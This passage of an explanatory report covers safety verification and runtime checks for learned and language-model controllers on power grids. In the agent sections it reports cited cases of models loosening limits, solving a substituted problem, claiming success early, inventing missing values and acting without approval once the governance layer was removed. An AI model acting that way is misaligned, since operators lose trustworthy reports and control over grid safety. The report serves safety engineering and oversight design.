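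In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) include such errors in the proof. They assume that the estimate could be wrong by any amount up to a set maximum, and look for the combination of errors that does the most harm. Their examples are a taxiing aircraft and a rover, but the same reasoning would lead the town's controller to generate 10 MW more than the rule requires. The guarantee fails if a real error is larger than the assumed maximum, which a broken meter or an attacker could cause.

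#### Conditions and requirements outside the proof

A proof covers only the conditions in *X*. Giraud and colleagues' bounds cover loads only up to 100% of nominal, so they do not apply if one town needs 101%. A company using such a network would need to check that the grid is still inside *X* before each decision, and have a fallback for when it isn't.

It would also need to list every requirement. Giraud and colleagues apply their limits to the intact grid at a single moment. They leave for future work the limits on how fast generators can change output, and they don't include the N-1 rule, so importing all 120 MW into the town would pass.

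#### A changed grid

When a line goes out of service, power takes different paths, and a proof for the intact grid no longer applies. Han and colleagues note that any such change invalidates earlier neural Lyapunov functions, so they built theirs from reusable parts.

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026) describes how a network that predicts the voltages of an intact grid can also predict them after a line is lost. The method keeps the lost line in the model and adds power at its two ends to cancel out what the line would carry. The amount of added power depends on the voltages, so the method predicts the voltages, adjusts the added power and repeats until the predictions stop changing.

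The researchers worked out conditions that guarantee the repeated calculation will settle on one answer, and showed that a network for a 118-bus test grid met them for every single-line outage they tested. The guarantee does not cover whether the answer is accurate or whether the grid would stay within its limits. They checked accuracy by experiment. Their network only makes predictions, but a similar method might let engineers extend a controller's proof to the failures on a company's N-1 list without training a new network for each one.

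#### Retraining

Retraining changes the formula, so the old proof no longer applies. But engineers can rerun a proof automatically, unlike a four-month human review. Giraud and colleagues allowed at most five minutes for each search, so proof tools might keep up with weekly retraining, although a large grid has thousands of limits to check. The company could then keep the old version in service if the new one failed. People would still need to review the grid model and the requirements when those changed.

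### How the largest proofs compare with real grids

Bound propagation can handle much larger grids when the problem is simpler. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) applied interval bounds to dispatch problems with up to 8,316 buses and 6,289 possible failures. Calculating the bounds for one period took 23.8 seconds on average at the largest size. On grids of up to 617 buses, which were small enough for a conventional solver to find the exact answer, the average gap between the bound and that answer was below 4% for every grid size, but the largest gap was 22.56%.

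The calculation sets an upper bound on the economic value of any possible dispatch, counting broken limits as a cost, so it can show that a problem has no acceptable solution. It does not involve a learned controller. It also uses a linear approximation that treats voltages as constant, so it could not have revealed the danger in Spain in 2025.

| Work | Largest case with a formal result | What the researchers established |
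|---|---|---|
| Giraud and colleagues | 793 buses | Ceilings on violations by a dispatch network, mostly above zero |
| Rahman and colleagues | 118 buses | Voltage predictions settle after the loss of a line |
| *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* | 2 generators | The system returns to its operating point from a known region |
| Tekeler and colleagues | 8,316 buses | Ceilings on the value of any dispatch, with simplified physics |

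Engineers' models of the largest interconnected grids have tens of thousands of buses. A proof that a learned controller is safe on that scale would have to cover full alternating-current physics, thousands of possible failures and the controller's neurons together, and all of these results fall far short of that.

Local controllers are a more realistic target for proof. France's zonal controllers use conventional optimisation, but a learned replacement for one would work on roughly the scale of the 57-bus grid, where Giraud and colleagues proved that their network would not overload any line. They did not prove that it would stay within voltage and generator output limits on that grid, because their ceilings on those violations were still above zero. A company that wanted to prove this as well would probably need a smaller network or a narrower range of conditions.

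## Can each decision be checked before it is carried out?

A company can use a learned controller without proving anything about it if a simpler program tests each proposed decision before it reaches the equipment. This runtime check only has to cover the grid's present condition, whereas a proof of the controller would have to cover every condition that might occur. Checking a decision is also easier than making one, because the checker only has to determine whether a single combination of outputs breaks a limit. Engineers can write the checker from the ordinary equations of the grid, keep it short enough to review line by line, and leave it unchanged when they retrain the controller.

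Safety then depends on the checker, on the data it uses and on what happens after it rejects a proposal.

### The steps of a check

The checker first rejects measurements that are too old, because a ten-minute-old reading may describe a grid that has since lost a line. It then tests whether the remaining readings are plausible. The error alarm in state estimation partly does this by comparing readings with one another, and simple physical rules can catch more errors. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, tested four controllers on working copies of household circuits, each with solar panels, a battery and an emulated car charger. After a meter failed, one controller received the previous day's readings in the wrong order. It forecast 300 to 400 watts of solar power at midnight and set the car charger too high. A rule that solar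 panels produce nothing at night would have caught the error.

The next step is a power-flow calculation, because a dispatch proposal lists what the generators should produce but not what each line would carry. The checker solves the grid's equations for the voltage at every bus, uses the voltages to calculate the flow on each line, and compares both with their limits. Giraud and colleagues note that a successful calculation also guarantees that supply and demand balance exactly. If the calculation finds no solution, the checker should reject the proposal.

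The N-1 test repeats the calculation with equipment missing. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes how to do this for switching actions. For each line on a list, the software simulates the next step with the proposed action taken and that line lost, then records the highest loading on any remaining line. The researchers used the results to find good actions for training an agent, but a checker could use the same calculation to accept or reject a proposal.

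The checker can then accept the proposal, correct it or reject it. If it rejects the proposal, the fallback takes over, which might be the last approved plan or a simpler controller. An acceptance needs an expiry time because demand may rise between the check and the command.

### The town's plan and its certificate

The proposal to import all 120 MW over the town's two 100 MW lines passes the check when both lines are in service. It fails the N-1 test, in which the checker removes one line from its model, because the remaining line would be overloaded by 20 MW.

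The corrected plan imports 100 MW and generates 20 MW locally, which costs 100 × 20 + 20 × 80 = 3,600 euros an hour. The checker can repeat the two tests to confirm that this plan is safe. Showing that no cheaper safe plan exists would normally require solving the dispatch problem again, but a certificate makes that unnecessary.

The certificate consists of two prices, which measure what one more megawatt would be worth:

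- If demand rose by 1 MW, imports could not increase, so the local generator would have to supply it. The price of demand is therefore 80 euros.
- If the import limit rose by 1 MW, the town could replace 1 MW of local power at 80 euros with imported power at 20. The price of the limit is the saving, 60 euros.

Let *m* be imports and *g* local generation, both in megawatts. Any plan costs 20*m* + 80*g* euros an hour, which is the same as 80(*m* + *g*) − 60*m*. Supply has to equal demand, so *m* + *g* is 120. The N-1 rule keeps *m* at 100 or less, so the amount subtracted is at most 6,000. Every safe plan therefore costs at least

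80 × 120 − 60 × 100 = 3,600 euros an hour.

The proposed plan costs exactly that, so it is the cheapest.

The check works even if the software that supplied the prices is unreliable. The checker only has to confirm that neither price is negative, that the price of demand is no more than 80, and that the difference between the two prices is no more than the 20 euros that imports cost. Any prices that pass these tests give a valid lower bound on the cost of every plan, so they cannot make an expensive plan look like the cheapest. They can still fail to confirm a good plan. Prices of 70 and 50, for example, pass the tests but give a lower bound of only 3,400 euros, which is too low to confirm the plan.

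On a real grid, the physics of alternating current can leave a gap between the best available bound and the cost of the cheapest plan. The certificate then gives only an upper limit on how much money a better plan could save.

### Three ways to defeat the check

#### An outdated rating

Suppose one of the town's lines can now carry only 90 MW, but the database still lists 100 MW. The checker approves imports of 100 MW. If the other line fails, the weaker one would be overloaded by 10 MW. The certificate doesn't reveal the problem because it relies on the same 100 MW figure. With the right rating, the town would import 90 MW and generate 30 MW, at a cost of 4,200 euros an hour.

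#### A limit that moves before the check

Dispatch software may have a good reason to change a line's rating, for example when cold wind cools the line and lets it carry more power. But if the checker reads its limits from a database that the dispatch software can edit, a faulty update could raise the limit to 120 MW just before the check, and the original proposal would then pass. Language-model agents that can redefine their own problem increase this risk. The checker needs its own copy of the limits, which the decision-maker cannot change, and someone else should have to approve updates to it.

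#### A safe ending with an unsafe middle

Suppose the company wants to replace one line with an identical spare, and the local generator with another of the same size. The grid is equally safe before and after, with two lines together importing 100 MW and one generator producing 20 MW. But if the software disconnects the old equipment before connecting the new, the remaining line has to carry all 120 MW and is overloaded until the new equipment is connected. Connecting the new equipment first avoids the overload. The checker has to repeat its calculation after every switching step to tell the two orders apart.

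### Projection onto safe actions

Projection replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe one. If *a* is the proposed set of outputs, the checker finds the set *u* that has the smallest sum of squared differences from *a* while staying within every limit. For the town, the proposal of 120 MW imported and none generated becomes 100 MW imported and 20 MW generated.

The nearest plan isn't always the cheapest. If the town had a second generator that cost 200 euros per MWh, projection would take 10 MW from each generator, because that split minimizes the sum of the squared changes. The plan would cost 4,800 euros an hour instead of 3,600.

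In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) included a possible failure in the projection. They simulated a house with solar panels, two batteries and a grid connection that could fail for an hour. The batteries always had to hold enough energy to last that hour. The checker calculated this amount by starting at the end of the hour, when the batteries could be at their minimum charge, and stepping back one minute at a time.

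Over 50 simulated days, the batteries met this requirement to within the solver's rounding error. A controller trained with a penalty for holding too little energy, but without projection onto this limit, fell short by up to 0.67 kilowatt-hours. Full projection raised the average daily cost by about 7%.

Penalties are still common in training. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) turns line and voltage limits into a penalty because strict limits leave a learning controller little room to explore. That is reasonable in a simulator. On a working grid, a controller trained this way could still allow a small overload if the saving were large enough, so it would need a separate check.

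Projection can make even an untrained neural network safe to run. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) describes a simulation of 21 solar installations on a 37-bus test grid. The neural network started with random weights and learned as it ran. The projection kept every voltage within 5% of nominal for all 604,800 one-second steps of a simulated week, whereas a standard rule for adjusting voltage broke the limits 22.3% of the time. The projection used a simplified grid model with a known maximum error, and the researchers narrowed the permitted voltage range to allow for that error. At first the neural network wasted a lot of solar power, but after a day it did almost as well as the best possible controller using the same simplified model.

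#### Projection on real equipment

In Ruddick and colleagues' tests on physical circuits, a checker ran every five seconds and adjusted the battery and car charger to keep each house's exchange with the grid within 9.2 kilowatts. All four controllers used the checker, but they all still exceeded the limit at times.

| Controller | Energy above the limit, in watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Decision tree produced by training | 27.1 |
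| Model predictive control | 295.5 |
| Simple fixed rules | 408.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 593.9 |

These are small amounts for 48 days of operation per controller. But the main circuit breaker of one house also tripped, because the checker was enforcing a limit that the researchers had set too loosely. The limit counted only active power, the part that does useful work, while the breaker responds to the total current, which also depends on reactive power. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers rewrote the limit to include reactive power as well.

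### Shielding in reinforcement learning

Projection suits quantities that can change by any amount, such as megawatts. Many grid decisions are choices from a list, such as which breaker to open, and may have no meaningful "nearest" alternative. Shielding is designed for these choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed two versions. The shield can give the learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace the choice only if it would break a rule.

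*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) gives the example of a shield that replaces any action that would completely fill or drain a battery. It warns that engineers need detailed knowledge of a system to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The effect of opening a breaker on a large grid is much harder to predict than a battery's charge, so the shield has to simulate it.

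Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a safety shield on simulated grids. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked any that would overload a line. In tests that began with a line outage on a small grid, an ordinary learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 out of 200 steps without the shield and 158 with it. A shielded controller that chose from a restricted set of actions kept the grid running for all 200.

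With the shielded ordinary controller, peak line loading still averaged 114% of the limit. A shield can block an action that would cause an overload, but this does not remove an overload that an outage has already caused.

On a larger grid, the ordinary controller survived all 200 steps without a shield, and its peak loading was almost the same as the best shielded controller's. Malik also describes the shield inconsistently, saying in one place that it looks for the closest safe alternative to a blocked action and in another that it does nothing. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that shielding helps.

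### Switching to a trusted controller

Projection and shielding correct individual actions, while the Simplex design transfers control to a different controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an unverified advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers have to certify only the baseline controller and the decision module beforehand.

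The difficulty is choosing when to switch. The module has to switch to the baseline controller before a limit is broken, while that controller can still keep the system safe.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) solves this for a microgrid, a small local grid that can run by itself. The paper calculates a function *h*, called a barrier certificate, that is positive wherever the baseline controller can keep the voltage safe. At each step, the decision module predicts the value of *h* after the proposed action and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches to the baseline controller if the result is zero or less, or if the system is so close to its operating bounds that the error estimate might not hold.

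Suppose *h* is 0.10 and falls by 0.03 at each step, and the prediction could be wrong by up to 0.02. The module calculates 0.10 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.05 and leaves the advanced controller in charge. At the next step, *h* is 0.07 and the result is 0.02, so the module still does not switch. At the third step, *h* is 0.04 and the result is −0.01, so the baseline controller takes over while *h* is still positive.

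The researchers tested the design in a detailed simulator, where a solar installation's inverter had to hold its voltage within 3% of 480 volts. They first used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

They also used a neural network as the advanced controller. In the simplest configuration, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the baseline controller, and the module never needed to switch controllers in ordinary runs. They then searched 100,000 starting conditions for small input changes that would make the network fail, and found 19 across three configurations. All 19 led to unsafe voltages when the network worked alone, but none did with the Simplex design.

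These runs lasted ten seconds each, and the proof relied on a mathematical model without noise. The model's voltages stayed within 0.21% of the simulator's, but nobody compared either with a physical microgrid.

| Design | What happens to an unsafe proposal | What engineers have to get right | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | The checker changes it to the nearest safe one | The limits and the grid model | No voltage breach in 604,800 steps |
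| Shielding | The shield blocks it or substitutes a safe action | The predicted effect of each action | Survival after outages rose from 50 to 158 steps |
| Simplex | The baseline controller takes over | The baseline controller and the switching rule | Switched about 9 milliseconds before a breach |

A company could combine these designs. Ruddick and colleagues' checker normally used projection, but it could switch to a simple fallback if a proposal was too far from anything safe. The fallback let the battery follow the household's own consumption and charged the car at the highest power the checker allowed. The fallback also needed checking, because charging the car at full power could have tripped the breaker.

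### Cooling Google's data centres

An early industrial use of AI control had similar safeguards. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to follow them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) put the savings at around 40% of the energy used for cooling. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the system had begun to control the cooling directly, with operators still supervising it.

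ITWeb describes a five-minute cycle in which neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system chose the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system then verified them. ITOps Times counts eight safety mechanisms in total. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules would take over.

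Cooling suits this design because a data centre already has conventional controls to fall back on, and a five-minute cycle leaves time for checks.

DeepMind later tried similar control in other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two sites, and describes keeping within constraints as one of the challenges. Energy savings are weak evidence about the safeguards. A grid company considering the same design would learn more from a count of the actions that the local control system rejected, and the reasons for rejecting them.

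### When the check takes too long

Some checks finish well within the time between decisions. In the solar simulation, projection took 8.6 milliseconds on a laptop, while solving the full optimisation problem took 1.02 seconds, longer than the one-second control period. Eichelbeck and colleagues' slowest check took 0.23 seconds for a controller that made one decision a minute.

A full N-1 test of a large grid takes much more work. Suppose a company has to test 5,000 possible failures and each power-flow calculation takes a tenth of a second. One computer would need more than eight minutes, which is too long for Australia's five-minute dispatch. Fifty computers could finish in 10 seconds, but they would need 100 seconds for a ten-step switching sequence if each step had to be tested.

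Checking takes even more computation if the software compares many possible actions. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a neural network to predict which switching actions risk an overload, so the controller has to consider only a few candidates. This is a sensible way to decide what to check first, but the network can be wrong, so the chosen action must still be tested against the grid's actual equations.

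Communication also takes time. Damare and colleagues ran their neural network on a computer outside the campus, and each message took 4.34 milliseconds to make the round trip. The controller acted every 3.2 milliseconds, so each action arrived one step late. A checker therefore has to test an action against the grid's condition when the action arrives, because the grid may have changed since the network computed it.

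A company also needs a rule for a check that never finishes, and the safest is to treat a missing answer as a rejection. Ruddick and colleagues' checker worked 99.97% of the time, but at one check every five seconds, that still means about five failures a day for each controller. They could not find a clear cause for the crashes.

### Errors that the checker shares

An independent checker can make harmful decisions much rarer. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the checker misses 1% of the harmful ones, one proposal in 100,000 would be both harmful and approved.

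But suppose 10% of the harmful proposals result from bad data that the checker also uses, and it misses all of those. Even if it still catches 99% of the others, about one decision in 9,200 would be harmful, nearly 11 times as many. Making the checker's calculations more accurate would hardly help, because most of the harmful decisions it misses would result from the bad data.

This happened in Ruddick and colleagues' experiment. The model predictive controller and the checker both overestimated how much power a nearly empty battery could deliver. If one of the batteries stopped discharging below 10% charge, it would not discharge again until it had recharged above that level. The manufacturers' documents did not mention this. The controller planned to use power that the battery could not supply, the checker approved the plan, and the house drew too much from the grid instead.

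A grid company can reduce shared errors by having a different team write the checker, with its own grid model and, where possible, separate meters. It can also compare each prediction with what happens next. If a battery should deliver 2 kilowatts and delivers none, the checker can stop relying on it before anyone knows the cause. This comparison comes too late to prevent the first error, so the company also needs some spare capacity.

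### When no safe fallback exists

The simplest fallback is to keep the last approved plan, but the grid may change after approval. If the town's demand rises from 120 to 125 MW and the local generator stays at 20 MW, imports rise to 105 MW and the town no longer meets the N-1 rule.

Projection cannot find the nearest safe action when no safe action exists. It was also used to keep a simulated building warm, in work by the same team as the solar simulation. On some cold mornings, running the heating at full power for three hours could not bring the temperature into the required range.

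A checker can avoid some of these situations by looking further ahead. Suppose the town's demand is 95 MW at midday and the software proposes shutting down the local generator, which takes two hours to restart. Either line could carry 95 MW alone, so the proposal passes an N-1 test covering the next 15 minutes. But if demand reaches 120 MW an hour later, the generator will not be ready in time. The checker should look at least two hours ahead and keep the generator running.

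Looking ahead doesn't help if the generator breaks down without warning. The town could import all 120 MW and risk an overload if a line fails, or disconnect 20 MW of customers immediately to remove that risk. The checker can calculate the consequences of both, but its limits do not determine which is better. The company has to decide beforehand which limits may be broken, and in what order, or keep an operator available to choose.

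## What changes when a language-model agent makes the decision?

When no dispatch satisfies every limit, an optimiser reports that the problem has no solution. An operator then changes the problem, for example by asking a factory to use less power. A language-model agent could do this too, because it can take a goal in ordinary language, plan the steps and call other software to carry them out. But a company that gives an agent this freedom no longer knows in advance which problem the agent will solve, so the result is much harder to verify.

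### What an agent adds

In the town with two lines, the dispatch program receives the demand, two prices and an import limit of 100 MW. It returns two numbers, one for imports and one for local generation. Engineers know every input and every type of output before they install the program.

Suppose the local generator breaks down one evening, and the company tells an agent to keep the town supplied as cheaply as it safely can. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's work into seven parts, which in the town might be:

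1. Interpret the goal by working out which procedures and market rules apply.
2. Gather information, such as the repair crew's notes and the weather forecast.
3. Formulate the problem, including what to do if it has no solution.
4. Choose tools, such as a power-flow program, and run them.
5. Turn the solution into switching orders, carry them out and correct any errors.
6. Negotiate with others, such as the factory or the owner of a battery.
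7. Remember what worked.

The company can't list the possible results in advance, even if it freezes the language model's weights. The agent may make one plan if it reads the crew's note that the repair will take an hour, and a different plan if it misses the note.

### Permission for an action and permission for a goal

A language-model agent receives a goal and works out the actions itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that this freedom conflicts with how grid companies give permission. Grid rules authorise single actions, such as an order to a power station, one step in a switching sequence or a new relay setting, and companies write those rules before the equipment goes into use.

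Conventional automation also stays within boundaries that people set beforehand, whereas an agent crosses them in every cycle. The town's agent might be allowed to change a line rating in a simulation, run the dispatch program and send instructions to power stations. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they would let the agent overload a real line.

Grid companies can tell a human operator to keep the region's lines within their limits without specifying how, because the operator has training, a licence and personal responsibility. They have no equivalent way to authorise software to pursue a goal.

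### Four predicted failures

Zhang and colleagues derive eight failure modes from this mismatch. They call these predictions because existing prototypes act only on simulated grids. Two concern what the agent reads, which may include data from restricted networks or text that it mistakes for an order. Another is a poor choice of simulator, and a fourth is trusting the agent too much in rare conditions because it did well in normal ones. The other four relate most directly to whether a decision is safe.

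#### Relaxing a limit

With its generator broken, the town needs 120 MW but may import only 100 MW. The agent could appear to solve this by raising the import limit to 120 MW in its model. An operator may have the authority to accept the risk of exceeding the limit, but nobody has given the agent that authority. The change is also hard to detect if the software then checks the plan against the new limit. A learned controller that only chooses outputs can't change the limit this way, although it can still exceed it.

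AgentiGrid, a planning tool that works on simulated grids, already allows this. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes commands that let the tool's language model change line ratings and voltage limits. The software then looks for violations of the changed limits. This is sensible in planning, where an engineer may want to know what a stronger line would allow and the software records each change, but the same design would be dangerous in a control room.

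Two of the four models tested also solved a different problem from the one assigned. The task was to cut the cost of running a 200-bus grid by adjusting the generators' output, but the starting dispatch was already economical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead changed which generators were running and cut the cost by 36.9% and 34.9%. All four had a standing instruction to keep exploring modified problems, which may have encouraged this. Still, someone who saw only the lower cost could have mistaken it for a better answer to the original problem.

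*Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a language model judges how important each constraint is and suggests how far to loosen it. This may help with difficult optimisation problems, but on a grid, the company responsible for a line should decide how much that line's rating matters.

Agents outside the energy sector also have trouble recognising that a task is impossible. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that skip steps they cannot complete or report success too early, even when they can report the problem. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed capabilities that tasks required and found that nine language models had limited ability to notice the loss. Neither paper tested an agent running a grid, but both make the prediction more plausible.

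#### Promising the same reserve twice

Suppose the town has a 20 MW battery. The town's agent counts on the battery to take over if a line fails, so it imports all 120 MW. Another agent, working for the battery's owner, sells the same stored energy to the regional grid company. If the company uses the energy before a line fails, the battery will be empty and the surviving line will be overloaded by 20 MW.

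Two agents can commit the same battery to conflicting plans. Each plan passes its own check because the battery could meet either commitment alone. People can make this mistake too, but agents could make it within minutes and pass the commitments on through several companies. Zhang and colleagues propose a shared register of commitments to prevent this, but they offer no experiment showing how often it would happen.

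#### Unsafe steps on the way to a safe result

An agent that writes its own switching instructions could put them in an unsafe sequence, as in the earlier example of replacing a line. This is the easiest of the four failures to guard against, because a runtime check can catch it if the agent submits the whole sequence and cannot reorder it afterwards.

#### Habits that nobody approved

Suppose the agent starts the local generator late on several mild evenings and nothing goes wrong. It stores a note that a late start is acceptable and soon starts the generator late on most evenings. The company never approved this practice, and no alarm sounds because every decision has stayed within the limits. The generator takes two hours to start, so on the first cold evening it isn't ready in time.

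Agents with this kind of memory already exist. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that studies how new connections would affect the grid. It extracts lessons from its failures and adds them to its instructions, which improves its accuracy without retraining. It passed 49 of 56 cases in a test of this feature. But an agent that learns this way may behave differently in June than it did when it passed a test in March, even though its language model has not changed.

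### Can a company hand over only part of the work?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seven parts of an agent's job are useful only together, so giving it just the safest ones, as a cautious company might, would not work. Without the ability to gather information, the agent is just a script that runs a solver. If it can't carry out a plan, a person still has to work out the switching sequence. If it has no memory, it starts every cycle from nothing.

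They support this claim with reasoning, not measurement, and existing systems are evidence against it. California's grid operator uses agents to analyse requests for planned outages, but human reviewers still make the decisions. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) offers a more direct test on the Greek transmission grid. In that study, a language model only chose analysis tools and explained the results. It completed 92.5% of ordinary requests, while a program that chose the tools by fixed rules completed 77.4%. The language model was therefore useful even though it handled only a small part of the loop.

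These requests were simple, and people still did the difficult work, since neither system decides what to do when a dispatch problem has no solution. But a company can benefit from letting an agent gather evidence and run tools while only its staff can change limits. The agent would then be less useful on the evening the generator breaks down, but it could not relax a limit by itself.

### Four rules for a Greek control-room assistant

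Mylonas and colleagues built their assistant around a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid with 35 buses and 46 lines, using real measurements. The language model can only propose actions. A separate program, which they call the governance layer, enforces four rules:

1. Only tools on an approved list of nine can run.
2. No request can use more than a set number of steps, normally five.
3. No action with side effects can run until an operator approves it.
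4. Every number that the operator sees comes from the analysis software or the request itself, not from the model.

To enforce the fourth rule, the layer does not allow the model to write numbers. The model receives a label, such as F1, for each result and puts it in its answer. The layer then replaces the label with the value, its unit and the time it refers to. If the model writes a number, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary. To enforce the third rule, the layer issues a single-use approval code tied to one exact action, so nobody can use the approval for one simulated outage to run another.

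The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including ordinary questions, requests for missing data, failures of the analysis software and deliberately misleading inputs. They ran each task five times with their main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B. The model chose the right tool in 96.5% of the 310 runs where this applied, and completed the task in 93.7% of all 590 runs. No run broke any of the rules. Fifteen times, the model proposed tools that were not on the list, and the layer blocked them all.

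They then ran the tasks three times with each of four models: Mistral-Nemo 12B, gpt-oss 20B, Qwen2.5 32B and Command-R 35B. Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, but again none of the 1,416 runs broke a rule. The layer took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

The table shows what happened when the researchers removed the layer or replaced the language model, with 354 runs for each version.

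| | Model with the layer | Same model without the layer | Fixed rules with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that acted without the required approval | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers whose numbers all had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Ordinary requests completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 | 144 of 186 |

Without the layer, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead unapproved. The model did not provide that protection by itself. No operator was overridden, because removing the layer also removed the step that requests approval. The model also invented values in all 30 runs where the data were missing.

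The share of supported numbers is low because the researchers removed several protections at once. When they removed only the two that deal with numbers, 93.2% of the answers to numerical tasks still had support.

The layer is conventional software, so the runs without a violation are evidence about that software, not about the models' judgement. The researchers did not formally prove that the layer works, and they assumed that an attacker could not alter it. The 1,416 runs repeated the same tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,416 different situations would be.

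### A permitted decision can still be a bad one

The four rules verify permission and the source of the numbers, but not whether a decision is good. In the town, an agent could obey all four by running an approved dispatch tool, finishing in three steps, obtaining approval and accurately reporting the tool's answer of 120 MW of imports. That decision would still break the N-1 rule.

The Greek study has milder examples. In 11 of the 310 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or the wrong details. For instance, it answered a question about forecast demand with a forecast of generation, and ran a power-flow study for the wrong hour. Every number still came from the analysis software, so these runs passed the fourth rule. The answers named their sources, so a careful operator could have noticed the mistake, but without an operator nobody would be reading them.

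A benchmark by some of the same researchers shows a larger gap. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the 20 most dangerous pairs of equipment failures on a 39-bus grid when they could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Mistral-Nemo supported every pair it reported with a simulation it had run, but it examined the wrong pairs and used only about a third of its simulations. On average, it found only about 1% of the worst 20. GPT-5.5 found 30%, and a simple program that started with the most heavily loaded equipment found 52%.

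GridMind, an earlier assistant from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, also takes its numbers from analysis tools. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) report that every model they tested succeeded at dispatch on a 118-bus grid. They had no reference answer for a second task, finding the five most critical lines. Five models agreed on the list, while the sixth chose one different line and reported a worst overload of 165% instead of 137%. The agreement among the five is some evidence that they were right, but they could all have made the same mistake.

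In one sample run, GridMind reported a solved dispatch with 4,242 MW of demand and only 3,868 MW of generation. It flagged the gap and suggested that the two figures might not be comparable. A person could investigate that warning, but an automatic system would need a rule that stops it from acting until someone explains the gap.

#### Checking the result itself

Software can check the quality of a decision by recalculating its consequences. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, the tutorial that recommends a verification gate, also describes GridDebugAgent. In the tutorial's example, the loss of a line leaves the voltage too high at two buses. The agent lowers the generators' settings, runs the power flow again and finds no remaining violations. That result is much better evidence of quality than a record of permitted tool calls. But the agent can also reduce customers' supply,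 so zero violations does not show whether it found a good solution.

A dispatch with a small average error can still break a limit. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) criticises earlier work that scored a language model's dispatch by its average error without checking the limits. In the town, importing 101 MW and generating 19 MW are each only 1 MW away from the best plan, but together they break the N-1 rule.

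Strong agents do well when someone else sets the problem and a program can check the answer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 types of small engineering task. The scoring program recalculated the physics and ignored the agents' explanations. Two of the agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Cursor with Composer 2.5, each gave acceptable answers to 40 of the 41 public tasks and all 41 newly generated ones.

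The scoring program also made a mistake in one task. All three agents in the main test correctly located a fault on a line, but the program marked them wrong because its model of the fault sensors contained an error. The benchmark's reference solution had the same error, so comparing the program with it had not exposed the mistake. A grid company could have the same problem if it builds an agent's checker from the same code as the agent's tools.

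### The approval rule without an operator

The third Greek rule depends on human approval, which a company removes when its operators step back. The test program gave the approvals, so the study did not test how well people approve actions. The actions were also mild, since they only simulated the loss of a line or started one of two kinds of forecast, and none changed the real grid.

Even so, the results show why the quality of approval matters. In three runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request had named two. The layer correctly held each proposal for approval but could not detect that it was incomplete. Only an approver who compared the proposal with the original request would have noticed the missing line.

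Other designers also rely on people. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, a platform from a US national laboratory. It can write programs that fetch data, run a stability study and then look for a new dispatch, so it has far more freedom than an assistant with nine tools. The researchers plan to test its answers on a simulated grid and keep people involved. Kroposki's later slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, show an operator answering yes-or-no questions, including whether to change generators' output. The next step in the slides is "fully automated" coordination of eGridGPT and the simulated grid, although the diagram still includes an operator.

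A company that removed the operator could replace human approval with a check of each action's physical effects. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested such a check on a simulated 14-bus grid. A program that chose actions at random, with a bias towards unsafe ones, stood in for a manipulated agent. It made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check of only the commands' format allowed all of them, while TwinGridShield blocked them all.

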